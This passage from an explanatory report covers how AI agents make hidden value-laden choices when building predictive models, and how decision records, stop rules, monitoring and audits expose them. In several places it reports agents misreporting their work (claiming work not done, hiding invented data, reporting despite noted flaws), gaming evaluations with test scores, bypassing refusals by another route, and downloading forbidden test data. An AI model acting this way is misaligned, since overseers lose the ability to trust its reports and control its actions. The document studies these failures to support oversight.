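- Performance ranking: the software listed all 55 targets by sensitivity.
- Relevance ranking: it listed them by estimated relevance to the goal.
- Both: it showed sensitivity and relevance side by side, and put the targets on the Pareto front at the top.

Each participant did both tasks, using a different interface for each, so 24 people used each interface. The software estimated relevance by comparing the target's wording with the goal's, and the researchers told participants to rely on their own judgment.

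The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. If the results follow a bell curve, a g of 1.34 means that a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower group about 83% of the time. A dash means the researchers gave no effect size.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Relevance, by text similarity | Relevance, by participants' judgments |
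|---|---|---|---|
| Performance ranking against both | +1.13 | −1.34 | −0.84 |
| Performance ranking against relevance ranking | +0.84 | −1.33 | −0.78 |
| No ranking against both | +0.84 | −1.16 | −0.75 |
| No ranking against relevance ranking | – | −1.14 | – |

People who saw a performance ranking, or no ranking, chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant, which Guo and colleagues call performance bias. Without a ranking, participants typically began with highly relevant targets and moved away from them to get higher sensitivity. Those with a relevance ranking also moved away, but kept to more relevant targets.

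Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. Whichever interface they used, they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" and said they had given relevance and performance about equal weight. One participant changed a choice after seeing that other targets had higher sensitivity, then found a reason those targets might be relevant after all. So a manager can't detect performance bias by asking the team whether it considered relevance.

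People who see a relevance score may simply pick targets that score well on it, so the researchers built a second measure, shown in the last column of the table, from participants' own comparisons of pairs of targets. On that measure the effects were more than a third smaller, and the difference between showing no ranking and showing both fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.066). The evidence that a performance ranking misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that people choose less relevant targets when they see no ranking.

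All four interfaces gave fast feedback, so the experiment can't show that speed causes the drift. The participants were students with at most 15 minutes per task, and the researchers had picked survey answers for which relevance and sensitivity conflicted. Experts might be less willing to give up what they need to know. But the professional data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed also tended to accept less validity when a target was hard to predict.

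Text similarity matched students' judgments of relevance about as well as the students agreed with one another, but it would be a poor safeguard for the extra-care programme, because "cost of health care" is close in wording to "need for health care". Nurses and doctors could instead rank the candidate targets before anyone trains a model, and the team could show that ranking beside every accuracy figure. This needn't slow the work down, since participants who saw both relevance and accuracy figures examined fewer targets than those with no ranking (8.5 against 14.8 on average), and 18 of the 24 preferred that interface to the other one they used.

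### Writing a decision record

A decision record puts these judgments in writing before there are any scores to chase. The team can draw it up in four steps:

1. List the value-laden choices. For each one, write down the option taken, at least one rejected alternative and the reason.
2. Mark what the tool may decide for itself.
3. Set the points at which the tool must stop and ask.
4. Name the person who approves each entry and answers the tool's questions about it.

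The rejected alternative is easy to leave out, but people rarely think of one on their own. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people what they believed about a data question, showed them an AI's analysis and then asked again. People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result relied on it too much. Those who also saw alternative analyses relied on it less, although they found the task more demanding. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative. Showing nine analyses instead of three added little, so two or three alternatives per entry are probably enough.

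A written record also gives the team something to check the software against. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested language models that build interactive tools to answer "what if" questions. When the models went straight from the question to a tool, some tools looked plausible but misrepresented the question, and only someone who read the code could tell. When the models wrote a specification first, it was correct for 52% of 405 questions, and for 80% after targeted repairs. Somebody still has to read the specification, because one in five was wrong even after repairs. An agent for the extra-care programme could write out its plan entry by entry, and the programme manager could compare it with the record before any code runs.

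Here is an invented record, written after the managers decided that the programme's purpose is to prevent emergency admissions. A real one would give names as well as job titles.

| Choice | Option taken | Rejected alternative and reason | Who may lose | What the tool may decide | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any emergency admission in the next 12 months | Next year's spending: the hospital spends less on some groups than on others who are equally ill | Very ill patients who seldom go to hospital | Nothing | Programme director |
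| Exclusions | Score every current patient, and keep incomplete records in training | Drop patients with no HbA1c result: this removes 6,000 of 10,000 villagers | New patients, whose scores rest on few records | How to fill gaps | Head of community nursing |
| Features | Age, diagnoses, prescriptions, past admissions, need for an interpreter | Race: equally ill patients would get different scores (kept in a separate file for testing) | Black patients, if the other features understate their risk | Which listed features to leave out, but not which to add | Medical director |
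| Metric | Share of the 1,000 highest-ranked patients who have an admission, with recall in town and villages no more than 10 points apart | AUC: it rewards sorting healthy patients who will never get a place | Patients in small groups that the metric does not compare | Model types and settings | Programme director |
| Threshold | The score of the 1,000th patient, with a lottery for ties | A fixed 0.5: the number selected would not match the number of places | Patients just below the cut-off | Nothing | Programme manager |

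The "who may lose" column is the hardest to fill in honestly. Almost every option leaves somebody worse off than another option would, so an empty cell usually means nobody has checked. With this target, patient D from the earlier example, who has six illnesses and lives far from any clinic, may lose a place to E, who has severe asthma. The programme director should know this before signing.

This record leaves many choices to the tool, which can search over hundreds of models, pick a solver and try several ways of filling gaps in the data. Listing every choice would make the record too long to read, and the approvers might miss the entries that affect patients most.

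Lee, Kuo and Ma (*Agentic Dashboards*, 2026) propose a similar document for agents that build data displays. It sets out the purpose of the analysis, the inputs and outputs, and the limits on what the agent may do. They warn that written instructions may not be enough to enforce limits that should never depend on an agent's interpretation, and suggest using ordinary program rules for those. They have not yet tested the proposal with users.

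### Preregistering a predictive model

Researchers in medicine and psychology often preregister their studies, which means depositing a dated plan before they see the results. Readers can then tell which decisions came first. A modelling team can do the same by giving someone outside the team a dated copy of its decision record before the tool runs.

The plan should set the target, exclusions, metric, groups to compare and largest acceptable loss of accuracy. It should also include a rule for abandoning the project, for example if fewer than a third of the 1,000 highest-ranked patients are admitted. Without such a rule, a team can follow its plan and still call any result a success, much as Claude Code did in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues.

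The search for a model can stay open-ended as long as someone outside the team keeps the final test records and releases them only once.

Guerdan and colleagues found that good targets often emerge from working with the data, which is an objection to fixing the plan first. The team can allow for this by exploring candidate targets in one early year of records, fixing the plan, and then building and testing the model on later years. It can also amend the plan afterwards, provided each amendment gives the date, the reason and the accuracy figures the team had already seen. Recording those figures makes performance bias much easier to spot.

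The car-loan team that Passi and Barocas followed switched its target to credit scores. An amendment would have been useful at that point, because an approver who had to fill in "who may lose" might have thought of the applicants below the cut-off. The evidence for committing to a plan comes mainly from hypothesis testing, so the benefit for predictive models is plausible but less certain.

### Who should decide

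In the sample record, the people accountable for the programme make the final decision. Data scientists can explain what each option would do, but they have no special authority over whom a hospital should help. Managers have that authority, but it is patients who could lose a place, and the hiring experiment by Estornell and colleagues found that the people who choose an algorithm and the people it rejects can see the same features differently.

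Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, put modelling choices to the public. Their example was a model that predicts whether an American on a low income has public health insurance, which an agency might use to target an information campaign. They wrote plain descriptions of eight choices. Four concerned the model:

- which of nine racial groups to include in training (511 combinations)
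- whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as features (4 options)
- how to group incomes (4 options)
- whether to use a simple or a complex model (2 options)

Together these allow $511 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 = 16{,}352$ different models. The other four choices are about how to evaluate the models, such as whether to compare recall or precision between groups.

The researchers recruited people mainly through a website for music experiments, where visitors also played a game of guessing whether AI had made a piece of music. They got usable answers from 517 people. For each description, fewer than 10% said they didn't understand it, though many people skipped questions.

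About half of the participants chose to keep all the racial groups. The most popular evaluation used the whole population and compared every group separately. These choices are better than those in much published research. In a review that Simson and colleagues cite, 53 of 59 studies of the COMPAS bail data reduced race to two groups by dropping or merging the rest. The researchers then trained all 16,352 models, and the one that matched the most popular answers came close to the best available combinations of performance and fairness.

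Two other results are reasons not to settle such choices by vote. The second most popular answer about racial groups was to train only on White people, though the wording of the question may have encouraged it. Participants also split almost evenly between comparing recall and comparing precision, so a vote would not clearly settle that important choice. The participants were internet volunteers with nothing at stake, and the researchers did not check in detail whether they understood the questions.

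Simson and colleagues suggest letting participants rule out options and leaving developers to choose among the rest. This would suit the extra-care programme, provided that a majority could not exclude a minority's records. A patient panel could reject a target or a feature, and the named approver would choose from what remained. The panel's questions should be about consequences, because most patients can say whether the programme should prioritise people likely to be rushed to hospital or people with the most illnesses, but few could choose between two loss functions.

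Participation can also be a formality. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation invites people's views but keeps all the power. They describe three kinds of participation. The first is unacknowledged work, as when web users label photos to pass a security check. The second is short-term consultation, which can end up being only for show. For example, when cities require public workshops before approving building projects, experts may hold the workshops and ignore what they hear. The third, participation as justice, requires long partnerships that address the causes of harm, which Sloane and colleagues think is difficult in a company that needs its product to spread cheaply.

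By this standard the insurance survey was consultation, as Simson and colleagues largely acknowledge. A hospital can at least pay its panel members and make their influence easy to check, by telling them in advance which entries they may block and adding every objection and its answer to the decision record. If the panel has not changed any entries after a year, the hospital either anticipated its views very accurately or ignored them.

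### Watching an agent while it works

A record written in advance can't cover every choice, and people find it hard to follow the ones an agent makes while it works. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports that 8 of 10 participants at some point couldn't tell what the agent had done, which defaults it had used or where the analysis stood. According to *Atlas* (2026), researchers who can't reconstruct an agent's choices and assumptions may become less willing to delegate work to it.

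Several systems from 2026 are designed to make these choices visible during the run. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) draws the analysis as a timeline showing each plan, its findings and the data columns involved. The user can pause, edit or stop a plan, or point to a column and tell the agent to ignore it. Columns that play a larger part have larger labels, so a nurse watching the extra-care run might notice that billing data dominated it. Twelve students gave the system an average usability score of 87 out of 100. The study didn't compare it with another interface or measure whether users caught more mistakes.

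*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI system to read the agent's log, summarise the work at five levels of detail and attach warnings to suspicious steps. In a test with 15 people, those who used MUSE took 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% less than people in the two comparison conditions, and felt more confident about their results.

However, people's confidence is a poor measure of how well they oversee an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions. Their interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (g = 0.85). In these studies,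 people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they suggest that a list of assumptions can reassure people without making them much more accurate.

Users may also need to ask why the agent made a choice. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) found that showing an agent's work in steps made checking easier, but participants often found the explanations too short on detail to judge whether its choices were appropriate. *Intent Graph* (Yang, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of choosing a target. Its system links each concept in a question to the data columns that could measure it, so an analyst can see and dispute the link. A manager who asked about "need" might see spending, admissions and illnesses side by side. A user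 study is planned, but there are no results yet.

### When the tool should stop and ask

If an agent asks about everything to avoid hidden assumptions, people soon stop reading the questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust.

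In commercial agents, the only alternative to frequent prompts is often an automatic reviewer over which the user has little or no control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the number of prompts. One is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, which by Anthropic's figures cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But a sandbox doesn't stop a script from dropping 15,000 patients. The other is to have the user approve a whole plan at once instead of each step. A decision record does this for value judgments, so the tool only needs to ask about the unforeseen ones.

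For those, a reasonable rule is that the tool stops only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The choice is value-laden.
2. The decision record does not already settle it.
3. The choice would change more than 20 of the 1,000 places, remove more than 5% of any listed group from the data, or be impossible to undo.

The tool can usually measure the effect by running both options and comparing the two lists of patients. If a choice doesn't meet the third condition, the tool proceeds and logs the choice for review after the run. The group limit protects people whom the count of places alone would not protect. For example, deleting all 40 Somali-speaking patients would probably change only about one place, but it would remove the entire group. The four proposals below, with invented effects, show how the rule would work.

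| The agent's proposal | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use a faster solver | No places change | Goes ahead |
| Estimate missing blood pressure from similar patients instead of using the median | 9 places change | Goes ahead and logs the choice |
| Count an emergency admission only if the patient stayed overnight | 60 places change | Stops and asks the programme director |
| Drop patients with no HbA1c result | Removes 60% of villagers | Refused, because the record forbids it |

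An agent may not recognise that a choice is value-laden, so the team shouldn't rely on it to apply the whole rule. A short program outside the agent can count the patients in each listed group after every step, check that the target still matches its agreed definition and compare the features with the approved list. These checks also guard against workarounds. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then saw the agent continue by another route. Similarly, an agent forbidden to drop patients who lack a blood test might instead require three clinic visits in the past year, which would remove many of the same people. A count of the remaining villagers would reveal the loss under either criterion.

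The request should describe what happens to patients and offer an alternative. For example, it could explain that counting only overnight stays moves 60 places, mostly away from people with asthma, and that the other option is to count every emergency admission. A programme director couldn't learn this from "Run clean_data.py?" The request should go to the approver named in the record rather than to an analyst with a deadline, who has a reason to say yes.

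The tool should stop before some steps that are hard or impossible to reverse, however few patients they affect. Once the team has seen the results on the final test records, for instance, it can't use those records for a fresh test. Telling patients they have lost their places is also hard to take back.

The limits of 20 places and 5% are value judgments too, and the managers should adjust them with experience. If an approver accepts 30 requests in a row, the limits may be too strict, or the approver may have stopped reading. The team can find out which by occasionally including a request that should be refused.

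## Recovering the choices from a finished pipeline

Often nobody asks who made the choices in a model until the model is in use, and by then there may be no decision record. An auditor, who could be the hospital's own analyst, a regulator or an outside researcher, then has to work backwards from whatever the builders kept.

### An order of work for the auditor

Suppose the managers have used the list from the agent that they told to "find patients who need help", and a nurse asks why it contains so few villagers. The auditor can work in five steps:

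1. Obtain the code, the exact version of the data, the versions of the software libraries and the trace. Run the code and check that it gives the same 1,000 names. If it doesn't, these are not the files the hospital used, or nobody saved something the run depended on, such as a random starting value.
2. List every transformation in order, with the number of patients and columns before and after it. The list should include library defaults, which don't appear in the code.
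3. Mark every choice that has no recorded reason. Where there is a reason, note whether the agent wrote it before or after seeing a score.
4. Compare each choice with the stated goal.
5. Rerun the pipeline with reasonable alternatives and count how many places change hands.

Part of the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What the code does | Patients before and after | Reason in the trace | Fit with the goal | Alternative tried | Places that change |
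|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a random starting value | 50,000 → 50,000 | None | No bearing on it | Another value | 30 |
| Drops patients with no HbA1c result | 50,000 → 35,000 | None | Poor: removes 6,000 of 10,000 villagers | Keep them | 210 |
| Drops patients with under a year of records | 35,000 → 33,500 | Short histories are unreliable | Doubtful: newcomers may need help too | Keep them | 25 |
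| Predicts who will be in the top 10% of spenders | No change | Bills have no gaps | Poor: spending is not need | Count active chronic illnesses | 380 |
| Puts age and blood pressure on a common scale | No change | None | No bearing on it | Leave them as they are | 0 |

The first row gives a baseline, since changing only the random starting value reassigns 30 places. The 25 places that depend on short histories could therefore be due to chance, although the auditor should still check who those 1,500 patients are. A missing reason justifies a closer look but doesn't show that a choice matters. The agent gave no reason for rescaling age, which affects nobody, but gave one for the target variable, which affects more places than any other choice in the table.

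The trace might show something the final code can't, such as that the agent switched from emergency admissions to spending because that gave a better score. It may also contain the agent's doubts. According to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), the most common failure, found in 82.5% of the analyses it examined, was that the agent noticed a fatal flaw, wrote it down and reported its conclusion anyway. Searching the trace for words such as "limitation" and "proxy" is therefore an easy way to begin.

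The auditor may have trouble getting a trace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random starting values needed to repeat a run. A hospital that buys such a tool should have a contract that requires the vendor to provide the trace.

Software can do some of the checking, but it is much better at finding contradictions than at judging whether a choice was sensible. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a program that traces every number in a report back to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. A language model flagged 23 of those 25. The extra-care model's AUC of 0.86 would pass the tracing check however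 poor a target spending is, because the report, results file and log all agree on it.

### Hidden choices in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how much of this a reader could detect from a finished paper. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write up the results.

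The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen the answers online. Each record is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels it as accepted or rejected. A rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to build a model that predicts the label.

To check whether the systems peeked at the test data during training, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the rule perfectly without seeing those labels would be right about 80% or 70% of the time, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Four of the 40 runs scored between 97% and 100%. The researchers found no peeking in any run, but in seven runs, including those four, the system had used only part of the data or had made up its own. Agent Laboratory did this twice, once because invented data would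 make training faster, and mentioned it in neither paper. The AI Scientist v2 did it five times and did not always disclose it.

The choice of metric was equally haphazard. Luo and colleagues supplied two equally good metrics, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, but reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs when the colour metric came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as the F1 score or the training loss. The researchers found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look better.

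The order of a list also affected which data Agent Laboratory used. Given 20 datasets, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A hospital's agent that selected data the same way might leave out a clinic's records because they came last in the folder.

The most serious problem was selection on test results. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to pursue or report. The researchers gave this step five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. If the scoring step did not use test results, its choices would not have changed.

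| | Best candidate chosen: before / after reversal | Worst candidate chosen: before / after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% / 43.5% | 1.0% / 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% / 31.5% | 0.0% / 49.0% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation scores. Both systems used the test scores to help choose the winning model, so the scores they reported were partly luck, even though neither system trained its models on the test data.

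Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit finished projects for four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of which had the fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Given the trace and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It caught 78% of the faults, up from 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, down from 44%. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, so naturally occurring ones may be harder or easier to find.

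Even the better auditor would raise many false alarms if faults were rarer than in this test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pipelines have a fault. The auditor would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. The flags are useful for deciding where to look, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a pipeline has a fault.

### Tests of newer systems

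Those two systems are old for this field, and later tests give a mixed picture. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine newer agents each write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a check for honest, verifiable work, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or because the paper didn't match the code or the records. Agents also tended to reduce the scope of the task without being asked, which resembles the undisclosed use of partial data. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, and the other eight agents together passed on 10 of 120. GPT-6-Astra also did the grading, so its lead deserves some caution. Open research is also harder than building a hospital model, and agents may take fewer shortcuts on easier work.

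Auditing has improved more clearly, at least where the record of the work is well organised. For *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves each step in an ordered record. They took 50 claims from its report on a star-classification project, made 25 of them false, and asked a language model to find the false ones. The model's F1 score was 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

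It did less well with the messier records of two other systems. One report had dropped a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. An auditor therefore needs a way to connect each claim to the step that produced it, as well as a complete record.

A small test with human reviewers supported the same conclusion. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper. Four had only the paper and the code, and 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four also had the trace and an AI auditor they could question about it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were tiny and the researchers were testing their own system, but the difference is large.

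The same project also weakens the most reassuring result from 2025. An AI auditor found that Queen and colleagues' agent had downloaded held-out test data in an earlier run, although its instructions forbade it. The trace also let the researchers return to the last clean checkpoint, block the download and continue from there. Another system, Kosmos, fetched a benchmark's answers from the internet. Anyone auditing a recent agent should therefore check directly whether it accessed test data.

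An AI auditor's accuracy also depends on what it is told about the task. In one of Dong's experiments, an auditor wrongly flagged 68.7% of correct programs when its instructions opened with the whole scientific problem, and 36.0% when they described the specific step the program had to perform. With the narrower description, it also caught fewer of the faulty programs, 72.8% instead of 87.7%. A hospital comparing AI auditors should therefore ask what share of correct programs each one wrongly flags and what share of faulty programs it catches.

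### Rerunning a pipeline in 61,440 ways

The fifth step becomes a multiverse analysis when the auditor reruns the pipeline under every reasonable combination of choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, brought this method from psychology to algorithmic fairness. They used US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance, and varied nine choices:

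- whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither as features (4 options)
- which racial groups to drop from training (5)
- whether to rescale numbers (2)
- how to group ages (4)
- how to group incomes (4)
- how to turn categories into numbers (2)
- which type of model to use (4)
- how to split the records into training and test data (4)
- where to set the decision threshold (3)

This gives $4 \times 5 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 61{,}440$ pipelines. Across them, the equalized odds difference between racial groups ranged from 0, where error rates are equal, to 1, where they are as unequal as possible. Fairness was only weakly related to predictive performance (a correlation of 0.15 with the F1 score), so many pipelines performed about equally well but differed widely in fairness.

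The researchers then worked out which choices explained the variation. If $S$ is the fairness score, the share explained by choice $j$ alone is

$$\frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{choice } j]\big)}{\text{Var}(S)}$$

To measure how much a choice matters, an auditor can average the score over all pipelines that use each option, then compare the variation among those averages with the total variation. Some choices affect the score only in combination. Suppose there are two thresholds and two ways to split the data. The first threshold scores 0.2 with one split and 0.8 with the other, and the second threshold scores 0.8 and 0.2. Every option averages 0.5, so neither choice explains any of the variation alone, but together they explain all of it. An auditor who changes one choice at a time can misjudge how much these two matter.

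In the insurance study, how the records were split explained 37.5% of the variance, the combination of split and threshold another 31.3%, and the threshold alone 8.1%. The remaining 508 single and combined effects shared the other 23%. Few people would list the split as a value judgment, since it only determines whether the records are divided purely at random or whether the training and test data must contain equal proportions of insured people, of each racial group, or of both.

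Training so many models takes a lot of computation, but the researchers found that a random 1% of the pipelines, about 614, was enough to identify the most important choices. The shares estimated from such samples correlated with the full results at 0.996 on average. The rank order of all 511 effects was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.53, because most effects are tiny and hard to tell apart. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) also describes multiversum, a free Python package for running such analyses.

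Simson and colleagues warn against simply keeping the pipeline with the best fairness score. The analysis shows which choices people need to discuss.

### Fairness hacking

The second half of the study changed only how the models were evaluated. The researchers compared every racial group separately or compared White people with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 7 = 28$ evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9, and for 5.8% the scores covered the full range from 0 to 1. One model scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

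Simson and colleagues call it fairness hacking when someone picks an evaluation to make an unchanged model look fair. The extra-care hospital could do this by measuring the recall gap only among patients who had an HbA1c test, which leaves out most of the villagers.

Very small groups probably account for much of the spread. The equalized odds difference takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest of the nine racial groups made up 0.01% of the training data. The two smallest together made up 0.33%. A short calculation shows what this can do. Suppose the model finds 60% of insured people in every group, so it is perfectly even-handed, and a large group shows a recall of 0.6. A group with only three insured people in the test data can show a recall of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1:

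| Found among the three | Probability | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.40 |

The average apparent gap is 0.23, although the true gap is zero. If the group has just one insured person, which is quite possible when the evaluation covers only San Francisco, the average rises to 0.48. A gap of 1 requires one group to be at 0 and another at 1, which is much more likely when both groups are tiny. False positive rates have the same problem.

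This might also explain why the split mattered so much, since the split determines which few members of a small group end up in the test data. The researchers repeated the analysis five times with different random starting values and got very similar results. That rules out one unlucky split as the explanation, but not the small groups, which were present in every repeat. The 94.5% figure is strong evidence that people can manipulate a fairness score, but weaker evidence that the models treated large groups very differently.

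An auditor can test this by recalculating the spread using only groups with, for example, at least 30 insured and 30 uninsured people. If the spread shrinks a lot, most of it was noise. The auditor should still report each group separately, with its size and a margin of error, because merging or omitting small groups can hide real harm. Where a group is too small for statistics, the auditor should look at individual cases.

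### Comparing a reported result with the alternatives

An auditor with many reruns can also check whether the team's reported result is typical of them. Miao and colleagues, whose agents reached different conclusions about immigration when given different beliefs, propose measuring this with an m-value. Like a p-value, it measures how unusual a result is, but it compares the result with those of other reasonable analyses of the same data, rather than with those of the same analysis repeated on new data.

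Let $t_0$ be the reported result and $T_1, \dots, T_K$ the results of $K$ other analyses. Count how many are at or below $t_0$ and how many are at or above it, take the smaller share and double it:

$$m = 2\min\left(\frac{\#\{T_k \le t_0\}}{K},\; \frac{\#\{T_k \ge t_0\}}{K}\right)$$

For example, the hospital reports that recall differs by 4 percentage points between town and villages. The auditor collects 200 reasonable pipelines. Five have a gap of 4 points or less and 195 have a larger one, so $m = 2 \times 5/200 = 0.05$. If the auditor is only worried that the hospital picked a flatteringly small gap, they can skip the doubling and use 0.025. The estimate is rough, because the standard error of the doubled figure is $2\sqrt{0.025 \times 0.975/200} \approx 0.02$, and it would be larger if many of the pipelines came from the same agent run and resembled one another.

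A method called Agentic Bootstrap collects the alternatives. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing views and of one researcher with no stated view. Agents given these descriptions analyse the data independently and log every model they fit, including those they discard. A separate agent then removes analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained, at a cost of about $100.

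Miao and colleagues expressed each result as a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as statistically significant. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a significant effect in either direction. One human team had reported −12.2, with an m-value of 0.03, which means that about 66 of the 4,392 analyses produced a value that low or lower.

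If the human teams had picked their analyses at random from the same range as the agents, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people analysed the data in ways the agents did not, since about 20% of the human analyses used model types that the agents never used.

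A small m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. A team that searches for a less discriminatory model picks the smallest gap on purpose, so even an honest search would produce a low value. The auditor should then ask whether the team disclosed the search and whether the gap stayed small on new records. The m-value depends on the agents, their instructions and the reviewer that decides which analyses are reasonable. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a different agent, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of 0.05, but they tried this on only one question.

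### Alternatives that nobody lists

A rerun can vary only the options someone listed, and the target variable usually isn't one of them. All 61,440 insurance pipelines predict the same column. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity that their agents had to estimate, because the results would otherwise have been hard to compare. Miao and colleagues let agents choose among several measures of support for welfare, but supplied the measures themselves.

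For the extra-care programme this is a serious gap. If every pipeline predicts spending, every list ranks patients by expected spending, and the lists may agree closely only because they share the same fault. Adding targets is feasible. Using three targets instead of one would raise the number of pipelines from 61,440 to 184,320, and 1% of those is about 1,843. The auditor should then compare who gets places under each target, as described earlier, rather than the accuracy scores.

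Even a careful list of choices will miss some. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, note that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from runs in the Bertran study didn't fit the categories the researchers had prepared, and that one such choice changed a conclusion. Their software starts without a list. It reads the code and reports from many analyses, groups choices that answer the same question, and links each choice to the lines of code that carry it out. It also marks "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the written report. It would suit the auditor's third step.

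But software of this kind finds a choice only where at least two analyses differ. Both coding agents in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues always dropped incomplete rows, so comparing their runs would not reveal that choice. People who know the patients are more likely to notice it. The nurse who asked about the villagers had found the effect of dropping incomplete rows without reading any code.

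### Whether automation makes choices easier to see

There is a good argument that automation helps auditors. Miao and colleagues point out that human analysts rarely record every model they consider and discard, while an agent can log all of them with almost no effort. They conclude that AI makes the range of possible analyses easier both to search and to audit. When 73 human teams studied the immigration question, the organisers tried afterwards to explain the differences between the teams' results from the choices they could identify, but 95% of the variance remained unexplained, according to Balaji and colleagues. Passi and Barocas could describe how the car-loan team drifted from one target to another only because they had followed the project.

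The limited evidence on auditing supports this argument. An auditor with a trace can find faults that are almost undetectable in a finished report and can rerun the work from the point where it went wrong, which a human analyst's notebook seldom allows.

But a log helps only if the organisation keeps it and someone reads it. Most of the surveyed systems don't release traces, and agents produce far more material than people do. All the researchers interviewed for *Atlas* said they had difficulty making sense of agents' output and often or always felt overwhelmed by the amount. Some had built their own charts and tools to keep track of it. If a hospital ran ten agents and each fitted 100 models, there would be 1,000 models to examine, and a manager with only an hour would probably read the summary instead.

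A trace also can't fully replace the analyst. An auditor can ask a person why they dropped the villagers, whether they noticed, and what they would do differently. An agent will answer these questions too, but if the trace doesn't include its original reason, the answer may be a new explanation. And if the agent never considered keeping those patients, the trace won't show that it had an alternative.

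Automation therefore makes choices more visible in organisations that save well-ordered traces and give someone the time and authority to act on them. Elsewhere it can make choices harder to see, because the analyst who might have remembered them is no longer there. The auditor can make the list of choices easier to read by sorting it by how many places each choice moves and how many people it removes from each group. A manager with only an hour would then start with the choice of target, which moves 380 places, and the rule that removed 6,000 villagers.

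## What the law requires people to decide and record

An auditor can examine only the records an organisation kept, and a team with a deadline will keep few unless required to. European law will soon require written reasons for many of the choices in a predictive model. American credit law restricts what a lender may base a decision on and gives rejected applicants a right to reasons, but it has far fewer rules on how to build the model.

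### When the European rules start

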